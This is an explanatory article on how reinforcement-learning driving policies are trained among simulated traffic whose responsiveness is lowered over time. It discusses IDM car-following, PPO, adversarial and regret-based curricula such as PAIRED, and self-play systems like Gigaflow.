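# Adversarial curricula in reinforcement learning for self-driving policies

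## How simulated traffic trains a driving policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, adjusting it to score higher based on the scores its actions receive. For self-driving cars, this produces a policy, a rule that maps what the car observes to steering and acceleration. Nearly all of this learning happens in simulation. The policy controls a simulated car called the ego vehicle, and all other moving road users are called surrounding agents. In an adversarial curriculum, surrounding agents give way to the ego vehicle less often, or oppose it more, as training proceeds.

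A policy learns partly from how the surrounding traffic responds to it. In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) trained a policy among simulated cars that brake for whatever is in front of them. The policy then collided in 6.5% of episodes in the same kind of traffic, but in 25% among cars that retraced recorded human drives. They attribute the difference to the braking cars, which left the policy little incentive to learn to avoid collisions itself.

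### Observation, action, reward, episode

A simulator advances in short time steps. At each step, the policy gets an observation, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. One run from the starting positions to the end of the scene is called an episode.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple training setup. At each step, the policy observes the car's own state and goal, up to 200 road points within 50 metres, and the relative positions and velocities of nearby vehicles, but nothing from earlier steps. It then chooses one of 91 actions, each combining one of seven accelerations with one of thirteen steering angles. An episode lasts nine seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. The reward is +1 for coming within two metres of the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road.

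Even a reward this small favours pushing in over waiting too long. In this set-up the episode continues after a collision, so a car that pushes in, takes one collision penalty and still reaches its goal earns 0.25, while a car that waits for a gap until the nine seconds run out earns 0. Training maximises the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a goal 90 steps away keeps about 40% of its value, which also favours reaching it sooner.

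The usual way to turn rewards into better driving is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The current policy first drives for a while in many copies of the simulator. The algorithm then estimates an advantage *A* for each action: how much better things turned out than a second learned function had predicted for that situation. Finally it adjusts the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so, and the new policy goes out to drive. What sets PPO apart is a limit on the size of each adjustment. It maximises the average of

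$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, a successful action that had a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. The limit matters a good deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with it and −0.39 without any such restraint.

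This calculation does not record why an action led to a reward. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts in front of another car and reaches its goal. The reward is +1 whether there was room to merge or the other car had to brake hard, so the cut-in becomes more probable in both cases. If every simulated car always brakes, training never includes an episode in which the same cut-in ends in a crash.

### Simulators and the traffic in them

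CARLA and Waymax are simulators that come up often in this research. CARLA, which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released as open-source software, renders whole towns on a game engine so that a policy can learn from camera images. Waymax, from Waymo Research and Google DeepMind, doesn't render images. It represents road users by their positions, speeds and outlines, and starts each nine-second scene from real recorded traffic.

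nuPlan is a simulator and also a benchmark, meaning a standard test with fixed scenes and a fixed scoring rule. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built it on 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The score for a scene is a weighted average of progress, safety margin, speed-limit compliance and comfort. The benchmark then multiplies that average by factors that drop to a half or to zero after serious failures. One such failure is an at-fault collision, which is a collision that the rules attribute to the ego vehicle. nuPlan runs the same scenes with two sorts of traffic, non-reactive and reactive, and the difference between them needs some explaining.

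In non-reactive mode, the surrounding agents use log replay, which means each follows its recorded real-world path whatever the ego vehicle does. The motion is human, but the people who produced it were responding to a scene in which the ego vehicle drove differently. If the ego vehicle cuts in too closely, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits it. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which non-reactive traffic accounted for the vast majority of interventions. Because the policy cannot avoid some of these crashes, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) counts at-fault collisions separately. One of its policies has a collision rate of 2.7% in replayed traffic, or 2.1% when only at-fault collisions are counted. Waymax counts any overlap between two vehicles, so its 25% probably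 includes some crashes that the ego vehicle did not cause.

Developers still train in replayed traffic, partly because it takes little compute and partly because some rewards depend on it. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reward a policy for staying close to the path that the ego vehicle's human driver took. That reward makes sense only if other road users also stay on their recorded paths, because the human's path would no longer be the right one if they reacted to the policy.

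In reactive mode, nuPlan's vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that keeps each simulated car at a distance from the car ahead. When a car cuts in, the one behind it brakes to follow the new leader. Pedestrians and cyclists stay on log replay even in this mode, because the developers judged that their behaviour was often uncooperative and hard to model. The cars in CARLA's original traffic also follow rules, which make them keep to lanes, obey lights and speed limits, and avoid one another.

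Surrounding agents can also be learned. Some imitate recorded drivers. For example, in *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-based cars with a generative model of human traffic. At a busy junction, the model's cars adjusted their turns to make room, while the rule-based cars kept to their paths. Other agents are trained through self-play, in which copies of the learning policy control them. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), every vehicle draws its actions from one shared network based on its own observation, and PPO updates that network from all the vehicles' experience at once. Early in training, a self-play car faced with a cut-in moves at random and often crashes. Later it tends to brake, since a collision lowers its reward too.

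### The Intelligent Driver Model, and the car it leaves out

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It had nothing to do with self-driving cars. In the simple form that *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) gives, a car's acceleration is

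$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here *v* is the car's speed and *v*₀ is its desired speed on an empty road. The gap to the car ahead is *s*, and it closes at speed Δ*v*. The constants are the maximum acceleration *a*, the comfortable braking rate *b*, the gap at standstill *s*₀ and the time gap *T* that the car keeps to the one ahead. The first two terms in the bracket bring the car up to its desired speed. The last term slows it when *s* is small compared with the desired gap *s*\*. Because *s*\* grows with the closing speed, the car starts braking early, and the model produces no collisions with the car ahead.

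How a simulated car brakes depends heavily on which vehicle counts as "the car ahead". *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 1.6 m/s², *s*₀ = 2 m and *T* = 2 s. For example, a car with these settings might be travelling at its desired speed of 10 m/s when the ego vehicle merges 20 metres in front of it at 5 m/s. If the ego vehicle counts as the car ahead, the desired gap is 2 + 20 + 14 = 36 metres, the ratio *s*\*/*s* is 1.8, and the acceleration is 2 × (1 − 1 − 3.24), or about −6.5 m/s². This hard braking prevents the crash.

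If the formula ignores the ego vehicle, the leader is a lorry 100 metres ahead, also doing 10 m/s. The gap is not closing, the desired gap is 22 metres, and the acceleration is −0.1 m/s². The car barely slows and hits the ego vehicle about four seconds later. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the wrong leader. In that 2021 work, the simulated cars behave this way by default. They keep their distance from one another but do not react to the ego vehicle, so they can hit it.

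The crash is still avoidable. If the ego vehicle accelerates at a little over 0.6 m/s² after merging, it matches the other car's speed before the gap closes. A situation like this, in which some feasible action by the ego vehicle avoids the collision, is called a solvable scenario. Because the formula no longer includes the ego vehicle, the other car doesn't respond to it, and the policy can learn to avoid the crash without the other car's help.

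A simulated car can also fail to respond to the ego vehicle without anyone intending it. IDM responds only to the vehicle ahead in its lane. Peng and colleagues show a junction where the IDM car coming from the right always takes the right of way, as if the ego vehicle were not there. A benchmark's "reactive" mode can therefore include cars that respond readily to a vehicle in their lane but barely respond to one crossing it.

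### Responsiveness, and ways to lower it

Responsiveness, written *q*, is the probability that a surrounding agent adjusts to the ego vehicle when their paths conflict. A developer can lower *q* in several ways, not all of which produce the same traffic.

The most direct method is to set the chance of yielding. In the merging study with the IDM settings above, each car is cooperative with a probability set between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2, and a cooperative car sets its desired speed to zero when the ego vehicle nears the point of conflict. A related design gives each driver a degree of cooperation. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) trained a merging policy among such drivers in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) states the rule that a car on the main road disregards the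 merging ego vehicle if the ego vehicle's time to the merge point is at least *c* times its own. With *c* = 0.5, a car four seconds from the merge point yields only to an ego vehicle less than two seconds away. With *c* = 0, it never yields. Because *c* is a threshold, not a probability, the value of *q* it produces depends on how boldly the ego vehicle drives.

Replaying a larger share of the traffic also lowers *q*, the chance that the other car in a conflict yields. If a share ρ of the cars replays a log and the rest yield with probability *p*, then *q* = (1 − ρ)*p* for a car picked at random. *DriveZero* (2026), for example, trains a policy in a blend of log replay and IDM cars labeled "mixed50". But ρ alone can be a poor guide to *q*, because the cars in conflicts are not picked at random. Peng and colleagues replay most of the traffic but let their learned model drive the few agents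 that interact most strongly with the ego vehicle, so those agents still respond to it.

Slowing a car's reactions is a milder measure. IDM responds at once, whereas many older car-following models described by Treiber and colleagues include a reaction time. If the car in the example above reacts one second late, the gap has shrunk to 15 metres and the formula gives −11.5 m/s², which exceeds the 2021 study's braking cap of 10 m/s². Braking at the cap still avoids the crash easily, because slowing to the ego vehicle's speed within 15 metres takes only about 0.8 m/s². A four-second delay has the same effect as not reacting at all.

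Self-play has no formula to edit, so the developer has to change what the other agents observe or how they are rewarded. If the developer deletes the ego vehicle from their observations, they can yield to it only by luck. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) has an option, off by default, that randomly blanks out parts of what an agent observes, including its neighbours. The paper presents this as practice for faulty perception, but it would also make agents less responsive. The developer can instead shrink the collision penalty for the surrounding agents. With the reward from the start of this section, pushing through and colliding once is worth 0.25, and cutting the penalty from 0.75 to 0.2 raises that to 0.8. *TerraTransfer* (2026) follows the self-play system Gigaflow in redrawing the weight of every reward term, including collisions, for each agent in each episode, so some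 drivers are penalised much less for a crash than others.

### Indifferent and hostile agents

All of these changes make surrounding agents indifferent, meaning that their paths would be the same if the ego vehicle were not there. An adversary is a surrounding agent that someone has chosen or trained to make the ego vehicle fail, and its path can depend closely on the ego vehicle. Because an adversary may adjust to the ego vehicle at every step in ways that make failure more likely, hostility is not just a very low *q*.

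Whether simulated traffic is indifferent or adversarial affects what a policy can learn. If an indifferent car is about to cross a junction, the ego vehicle can avoid a conflict by waiting two seconds for it to pass. An adversarial car can wait too, which prolongs the conflict, or speed up to close a gap that the ego vehicle has already entered. With enough freedom, it can make a collision unavoidable, and the collision penalty then no longer distinguishes good driving from bad.

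Many simulated drivers fall between courteous and hostile. Wu and colleagues give their IDM cars default, assertive and cautious modes and sometimes switch a car's mode within an episode. Even an assertive car follows a formula that makes it brake for the car ahead. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) goes further and assigns each agent a probing or a neutral role for the episode. As the neutral agents adapt, the probing agents have to escalate to keep earning their reward. The game is still not zero-sum, because neutral agents never receive an explicit reward for resisting.

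### Curricula, and hard traffic as a test

A curriculum is a rule that changes the training situations as learning proceeds. A responsiveness schedule is a curriculum that lowers *q*. It can lower *q* on a timetable, say from 1 to 0.2 in equal steps over the whole of training, or according to the policy's success, say by 0.1 whenever the policy reaches its goal in 90% of episodes. The argument for starting with courteous traffic is that a policy early in training must sometimes reach the goal to learn anything from a reward of +1 for getting there. Testing whether the *order* helps, and not just the presence of rude drivers, would require training a second policy at a constant *q* equal to the schedule's average.

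Self-play is less clearly an automatic curriculum in driving than in board games, where a better opponent is a harder one. People often describe it this way because the traffic improves along with the policy, and Wu and colleagues describe interactions that grow harder without anyone designing them. But the copies also lose reward in a collision, so a more skilled copy may be better at getting out of the way, and *q* could well rise during self-play.

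Developers want difficult traffic for both training and testing, largely for the same reasons. Most recorded miles are routine lane-following, so dense merges and aggressive cut-ins are rare in the logs and expensive to collect. Other scenes are too dangerous to stage. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the example of a child running into the road. A simulator can produce these rare or dangerous scenes on demand. Some test methods search for traffic that makes a finished policy crash.

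The traffic in a test should also differ from the traffic in training. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tests a self-play policy in log replay because the replayed vehicles, unlike its training partners, do not respond to it. It also uses cross-play, where the policy drives among agents it did not train with, in this case policies from separate training runs. *CounterPlay* (2026) tests a single ego vehicle in eight fixed kinds of traffic, from IDM to log replay.

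Reactive traffic can produce lower scores than non-reactive traffic. *CaRL* (2025) tested an ego vehicle in nuPlan that followed the path its human driver took. It scored 93.5 out of 100 in non-reactive traffic and 80.3 in reactive traffic. The human's path fits the recorded movements of the other cars, but in reactive traffic IDM controls those cars and changes where they are at any given time. A drop in score from one mode to the other can mean that a policy relied on other drivers to brake, or only that it had never encountered this kind of traffic before.

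## Theory: what a policy should learn as other drivers stop yielding

How far a policy should rely on other drivers depends on how often they yield and how large the penalty for a collision is. In a simple example with invented rewards, the ego vehicle reaches a junction as another car approaches from the side, and the policy can go or wait. Going earns 1 if the other driver yields and −10 if the other driver doesn't, because the cars collide. Waiting earns 0.6 in both cases, because the ego vehicle still gets across, but later. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, a goal reward of 1 that arrives five seconds late is worth about 0.6.

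### Going or waiting at a crossing

The other driver yields with probability *q*, so the average value of going is

$$q\times 1+(1-q)\times(-10)=11q-10.$$

This exceeds 0.6 only if *q* is above about 0.964, so one unyielding driver in 27 is enough to make waiting the better choice. If the collision penalty is 1,000, the threshold rises to about 0.9996, or one unyielding driver in 2,500. A milder penalty lowers the threshold. If a crash here still left the car with 0.25, as it can in the self-play set-up of Cornelisse and colleagues, going would beat waiting as soon as about 47% of drivers yielded.

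If a schedule lowers *q* gradually, the value of going falls smoothly, from 1 at *q* = 1 to 0.78 at *q* = 0.98 and −0.1 at *q* = 0.9. But the best policy changes abruptly, from always going to always waiting, when *q* drops below 0.964. If the schedule runs evenly from 1 to 0.2, this switch comes after less than 5% of training, and waiting is best for the rest. Waiting is also best under training at a constant *q* of 0.6, the schedule's average. At this crossing, then, the order of the traffic can affect how well training finds the best policy, but not which policy is best by the end.

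A policy that finishes training at *q* = 0 has learned to wait. In traffic where *q* = 0.98, it keeps waiting and earns 0.6 where going would earn 0.78, a loss of 0.18 per encounter. A policy trained only at *q* = 1 makes the opposite mistake, going every time, and loses more reward. At *q* = 0.9, it earns −0.1 where waiting would earn 0.6.

Waiting may also be less safe than a guaranteed 0.6 suggests. *Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems* (Yang, Luo et al., 2021) cites a figure that 86% of crashes involving self-driving cars in California in 2018 were caused by the cars' conservative driving. Rear-end collisions made up 57% and sideswipes by other vehicles 29%. Since these add up to 86%, the figure seems to include every crash of either kind, which probably overstates the role of caution. Still, a car that stops when the driver behind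 expects it to go risks being hit, and the crossing example leaves out that risk.

More training in friendlier traffic would correct an over-cautious policy only slowly. Suppose the policy goes with probability *p*, and a single adjustable number sets *p* through a logistic (S-shaped) curve. Plain policy-gradient training, the family of methods to which PPO belongs, then changes that number at a rate proportional to

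$$p(1-p)(11q-10.6).$$

At *q* = 0, a policy that goes half the time gets a push of 2.65 towards waiting. Once *p* has dropped to 0.001 and *q* is back at 0.98, the push towards going is only 0.00018, about 15,000 times weaker, because a policy that almost never goes collects almost no evidence about going. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses the general form of this problem, the "hot stove effect", in which learners that avoid whatever looks bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell proves that the bias remains even if the learner keeps trying the bad-looking option, but less often.

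### Reading the other driver

Nothing at the crossing so far lets the policy tell one driver from another. Suppose now that some drivers brake early enough for the ego vehicle to see it. At *q* = 0.9, let early braking appear in 80% of the drivers who will yield and in 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 encounters, 900 drivers yield and 720 of them brake early. Of the 100 who don't yield, one brakes early. A policy that goes only when it sees early braking therefore crosses safely 720 times, crashes once and waits 279 times. Its average reward is

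$$\frac{720\times 1-1\times 10+279\times 0.6}{1000}\approx 0.877.$$

Always waiting scores 0.6 and always going scores −0.1. A policy that could perfectly predict whether each driver would yield would score 0.96, so using this imperfect cue achieves most of the possible improvement over always waiting.

The cue also removes the abrupt switch at 0.964. Going on the cue and otherwise waiting is the best available rule for any *q* between about 0.25 and 0.992. A policy that learns this rule at *q* = 0.9 needs no retraining at *q* = 0.98, where it earns 0.911, compared with 0.78 for always going.

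Unresponsive traffic therefore teaches a policy when to go and when to wait, provided that both kinds of driver turn up regularly and the policy can tell them apart in time. If it can't, it learns to wait for everyone. The schedule that lowers *q* from 1 to 0.2 ends just below the band. At *q* = 0.2, even a driver who brakes early yields only 95% of the time, which is too little to justify going, so the best policy is again to wait for everyone. Stopping the schedule at 0.3 would avoid this. A high collision penalty can also make the cue useless. If the penalty is 1,000, the single crash in the example above lowers the average to −0.11.

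The policy must also be able to observe the cue. The self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues has no memory, so it can detect that a car is slow but not that the car has just slowed down. In log replay, a car may brake early because its human driver was reacting to something else, and then drive on into the ego vehicle's path. If that happens often, early braking does little to predict which cars will yield.

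Too few unresponsive drivers is also a problem. At *q* = 0.99, going on the cue earns 0.916 and always going earns 0.89, so training that stops within 0.03 of the best possible score can easily leave a policy that ignores the cue. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They use the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" scores nearly as well as "go to the cheese". With returns scaled from 0 to 1, if the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy that always heads for the corner still counts as near-optimal. In driving, heading for the corner corresponds to assuming that other cars will brake.

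### Training for the worst case

Random traffic contains few of the encounters that would expose such a policy, so some methods use an adversary to find them. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots this way. While a one-legged robot learned to hop, for example, a second policy learned to push its foot so as to make it fail. The objective is

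$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right].$$

Here the policy *μ* chooses the actions *a*, the adversary *ν* chooses the actions *b*, and *s* is the state of the simulation. Whenever the policy receives a reward *r*, the adversary receives −*r*. The policy trains for some iterations while the adversary stays fixed, and then the adversary trains while the policy stays fixed. On four robot tasks, policies trained this way scored higher on average than conventionally trained ones, even when tested without an adversary.

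In driving, the adversary is another car. If it can choose whether to yield at the crossing, it never yields, so going earns −10 and waiting earns 0.6. Always waiting is therefore the best policy in the worst case. Going only on the cue earns less, 0.494, because 1% of drivers who never yield still brake early.

A stronger adversary could also ram the ego vehicle while it waits, so that every policy scores −10. The adversary benefits from creating such scenes because its reward depends only on how badly the policy does, not on whether any policy could have done better. Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success and that very large forces make learning unstable. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly notes that, for vehicles, the largest permitted disturbance is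 almost always the adversary's best choice.

Strengthening the adversary slowly does not solve this by itself. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tried it on the hopping robot in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They trained the robot for 100 iterations with no adversary, then let the adversary twist its joints with a tenth of the robot's own strength and raised this to full strength over 300 iterations. Once the adversary reached full strength, it could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

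Another option is to restrain the adversary through its reward. The 2019 vehicle-control work adds a cooperative term to this reward, so that the adversary favours disturbances from which the policy can recover. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise the adversary for attacking a robot that is already close to falling. Over five runs with a simulated walker, this gave higher and steadier returns than training against an adversary that ignored the risk of a fall. Training against one that attacked harder in risky moments gave the worst results. In driving, a restrained adversary might cut in sharply on an ego vehicle that is driving steadily, but back off from one already braking hard.

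### Training on regret

Dennis and colleagues change what the adversary maximises. Their measure is regret, the gap between the best score anyone could achieve in a scenario *θ* and the score the policy *π* does achieve:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_{\theta}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}U_{\theta}(\pi')-U_{\theta}(\pi).$$

*U* is the total discounted reward. Training then looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which they call minimax regret:

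$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Regret}_{\theta}(\pi).$$

If a collision is unavoidable, the best possible score is as bad as the policy's own. Regret, the difference between those two scores, is then zero, so the adversary gains nothing by creating the scene. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 in each of two scenarios, and another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Worst-case training prefers the first policy because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1. Training to minimize the largest regret prefers the second, whose largest regret is 1 rather than 100.

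The same comparison at the crossing looks like this:

| Policy | Driver yields | Driver does not yield | Average at *q* = 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | 1 | −10 | −0.1 | 10.6 |
| Always wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Go only on early braking | 0.92 | 0.494 | 0.877 | 0.106 |

Of the three, waiting is best in the worst case, but going on the cue has the smallest regret. A regret objective can therefore train a policy to respond to other drivers' cues, whereas a worst-case objective would train it to wait.

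Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called PAIRED. It trains a second policy, the antagonist, in the same scenarios, and takes the antagonist's score minus the main policy's score as the regret. This difference is the reward for both the antagonist and the adversary that designs the scenarios. If a scenario is impossible, both policies fail and the difference is zero. Because quicker solutions score higher, the adversary's reward is highest for the easiest scenario that the antagonist solves and the main policy doesn't. As the main policy improves, the adversary has to find harder scenarios, which creates a curriculum without anyone scheduling it. In one test on an unfamiliar labyrinth, policies trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after worst-case training and 0% after training on random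 layouts.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that if a policy can see which scenario it is in, and its largest regret is within some margin of the minimum, then its average score is within that margin of the best possible in any mix of those scenarios. A policy that relied on other cars to brake could not meet this condition, because the adversary would keep sending it cars that don't. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were better than random sampling at preventing the corner shortcut, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

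The guarantee weakens when the policy can't see which scenario it is in. At the crossing without a cue, always waiting has a largest regret of 0.4, and the policy can lower this only by sometimes going at random. Going in a random 3.6% of encounters lowers it to 0.386. That is a strange way to drive, but no further training can reduce the regret below 0.386. The adversary settles at *q* = 0.964, where going and waiting have the same expected return, rather than pushing *q* down to zero.

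Regret that cannot be reduced can halt learning. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal on opposite sides. An agent can only guess, so its regret there stays at 1. Ordinary mazes, which it could still learn to solve, have regret of at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps sending the T-mazes, and the agent stops improving on the rest. In traffic, crossings that give no cue about what the other driver will do could similarly displace a merge where better driving would reduce regret by 0.3. Beukman and colleagues propose holding the policy's behaviour fixed in scenarios where regret cannot fall further, minimising the largest regret over the others, and repeating.

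Regret estimates can also be poor. PAIRED's theoretical result assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist respond to the policy as well as they jointly can, but Dennis and colleagues note that training several learners together may not converge. If the antagonist is weak, a solvable crossing that defeats both policies looks the same as an impossible one. Other methods estimate regret from the policy's own scores. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current estimates fail to pick out challenging scenarios, and that larger environments make this worse.

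In driving, rewards often come only at goals and collisions, and regret estimates are noisy when rewards are rare. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* therefore also scores scenarios by learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the share of cars that reach their goals in a scenario. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when half of the cars succeed and is zero when all or none do. It filters out impossible scenarios without estimating the best score a policy could achieve, but it also filters out solvable ones in which no car has succeeded yet. Some methods instead check that a scenario is solvable before training on it.

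### The case for a gentle start

Easy traffic makes the most sense for a policy that can't drive yet. Its first actions are random, so it crashes often even when other cars yield. If moving mostly brings penalties, training makes moving less likely, and a car that stays still never gets the reward for reaching its goal. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in simulated pedestrians that are penalized for using energy. Early in training they rarely reach their goals, so walking usually brings a penalty and no reward, and they slow down until they stand still. One remedy the paper considers is to start with short walks and no obstacles.

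*MILER* (2026), a system for driving off structured roads, guards against the same outcome by starting with low penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, then raising them linearly over the first 2% of training. This resembles lowering *q*. At *q* = 0.9 without a cue, going beats waiting as long as the collision penalty is below 3, so raising the penalty from 0 to 10 also switches the better choice from going to waiting. But *MILER* applies full penalties for the remaining 98% of training. Lowering *q* throughout training is a much bigger intervention, and the risk of a frozen car early on doesn't justify it by itself.

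A gentle start may also help a policy learn to predict other drivers. At a junction without traffic lights, the policy has to learn to predict other cars while it is still learning to control its own. *State Dropout-Based Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022) separates these tasks. At first the policy receives the other vehicles' actual future states for several time steps, and training then removes this information one step at a time. According to the paper, plain PPO settles on a poor policy at such junctions and takes a long time to leave it.

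With an adversary there is a further reason to start gently, because the contest is uneven. Song (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning*, argues that winning is much easier for the adversary than for the policy, which often can't overcome it without expert help. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start with an adversary that acts at random and slowly make it competent. The adversary picks action *b* in state *s* with probability proportional to

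$$\exp\left(-J(s,b)/\alpha\right),$$

where *J* is the return the policy can expect after that action. When *α* is very large, all actions are about equally likely. As *α* shrinks towards zero, the adversary increasingly picks the most harmful one. The method lowers *α* according to the policy's progress. On simulated walking and navigation tasks it outperformed the original approach of Pinto and colleagues.

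The reasoning behind a gradual curriculum comes from continuation methods in mathematics, which solve an easy problem and then change it gradually into the hard one, using each solution as the starting point for the next. This works if small changes to the problem change the best solution only slightly. The crossing with a cue meets this condition, since one rule stays best from *q* = 0.992 down to about 0.25. Without the cue, the best policy switches abruptly from always going to always waiting at *q* = 0.964, so practice at going does not prepare the policy to wait.

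### How gradual change can fail

The most obvious danger is forgetting. The policy uses the same network weights in polite and hostile traffic, so updates late in training can overwrite what it learned earlier. A policy that learned to take gaps at *q* = 1 and then trains mostly at low *q* may lose the skill altogether. The slow relearning described above makes that loss hard to reverse.

Yang and colleagues point out that forgetting can combine with cycling when the adversary also learns. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always switches to whatever beats the opponent's last move never improves. In driving, an adversary might first ram cars that push in, so the policy learns to wait. The adversary then learns to block the junction, the policy learns to push past it, and ramming works again. If the policy has forgotten how to deal with ramming by then, the cycle starts over. Keeping a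 library of earlier opponents helps, but Yang and colleagues warn that realistic tasks can have an enormous number of strategies to store. They also consider it an open problem to build such curricula for tasks like driving, where cooperation outweighs competition.

A schedule also keeps changing the quantity the learning algorithm has to estimate. Each drop of 0.1 in *q* lowers the value of going by 1.1, nearly three times the 0.4 that separates a successful crossing from a wait, so an estimate learned at the previous stage is badly out of date. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises this concern about its own curriculum, which gradually increases the collision penalty. Its critic, the learned function that estimates the value of actions, has to fit noisy targets, which could lead the policy to a poor local optimum. That policy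 learns directly from the critic's gradients. PPO should suffer less at the crossing, because an error in its value estimate shifts the advantages of going and waiting by the same amount. The error can still distort earlier decisions, such as how fast to approach.

A slow schedule is also a problem because, as Song observes, new skills become harder to add as a policy approaches convergence. If the least responsive traffic comes last, the policy has to learn the hardest skills when it is least able to add them.

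If the surrounding agents are also learning, a gentle start can teach all of them bad habits. *Interaction-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents with Individual Goals* (Mohseni-Kabir, Isele and Fujimura, 2019) describes how one agent repeats a partly successful behaviour, the others adapt to it, and the first then adapts to them, until all of them explore only poor ways of driving. At the crossing, an ego vehicle that always pushes in could train the other agents to stop for it, which would make pushing in more rewarding. Both sides would then have to unlearn these habits when *q* is lowered later.

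Their remedy is also a curriculum, in which each car first learns to reach its goals on an empty road. Training then freezes that policy and adds a second network that learns to adjust it around other cars. In the test, two cars had to swap sides of the road, with random starting positions and goals. They succeeded in 94.3% of episodes after the two-stage training and in none after joint training from scratch. In an easier version, with fixed goals and less varied starting positions, both methods succeeded more than 97% of the time. The two-stage method also changes the network design, so some of the gain may come from the design rather than the order of training.

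## Training experiments with responsive, recorded and mixed traffic

### Self-play among drivers with different priorities

Copies of a single policy can settle into habits that work only among themselves. Gigaflow, a self-play system from Apple, makes this less likely by giving the copies different priorities. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to control up to 150 road users on each map, from pedestrians to large lorries. The reward function rewards reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and penalises running red lights and accelerating harshly. The simulator randomly chooses the weights of these terms for each agent and feeds them to the network. As a result, the same network drives some cars cautiously, runs red lights with others and, in rare cases, drives against traffic.

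An agent has access to its own weights but not to those of other agents. It observes the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but not their acceleration or goals, so it can judge whether an approaching car will stop only from that car's current position and speed. The ego vehicle at the crossing faced a similar problem, because it had to rely on an imperfect cue.

The recipe doesn't schedule changes to the weights, so it gives a constant share of less responsive drivers rather than a responsiveness schedule. It is hard to tell how far these drivers lower *q*, because only a low weight on collisions directly weakens a driver's reason to brake. The paper's examples are drivers who run lights or go the wrong way, and they may still brake for a car in their path.

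Responsiveness can also change as the shared network learns. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After a billion steps of training, only cars that started on the right got through. After ten billion, cars from the far left lane sometimes merged, and after a hundred billion, every car reliably got through without incident. Better timing by the merging cars could explain some of this. But a car can't cross several full lanes unless another driver leaves it a gap, so the other drivers probably became more accommodating too, which would mean that *q* rose during training.

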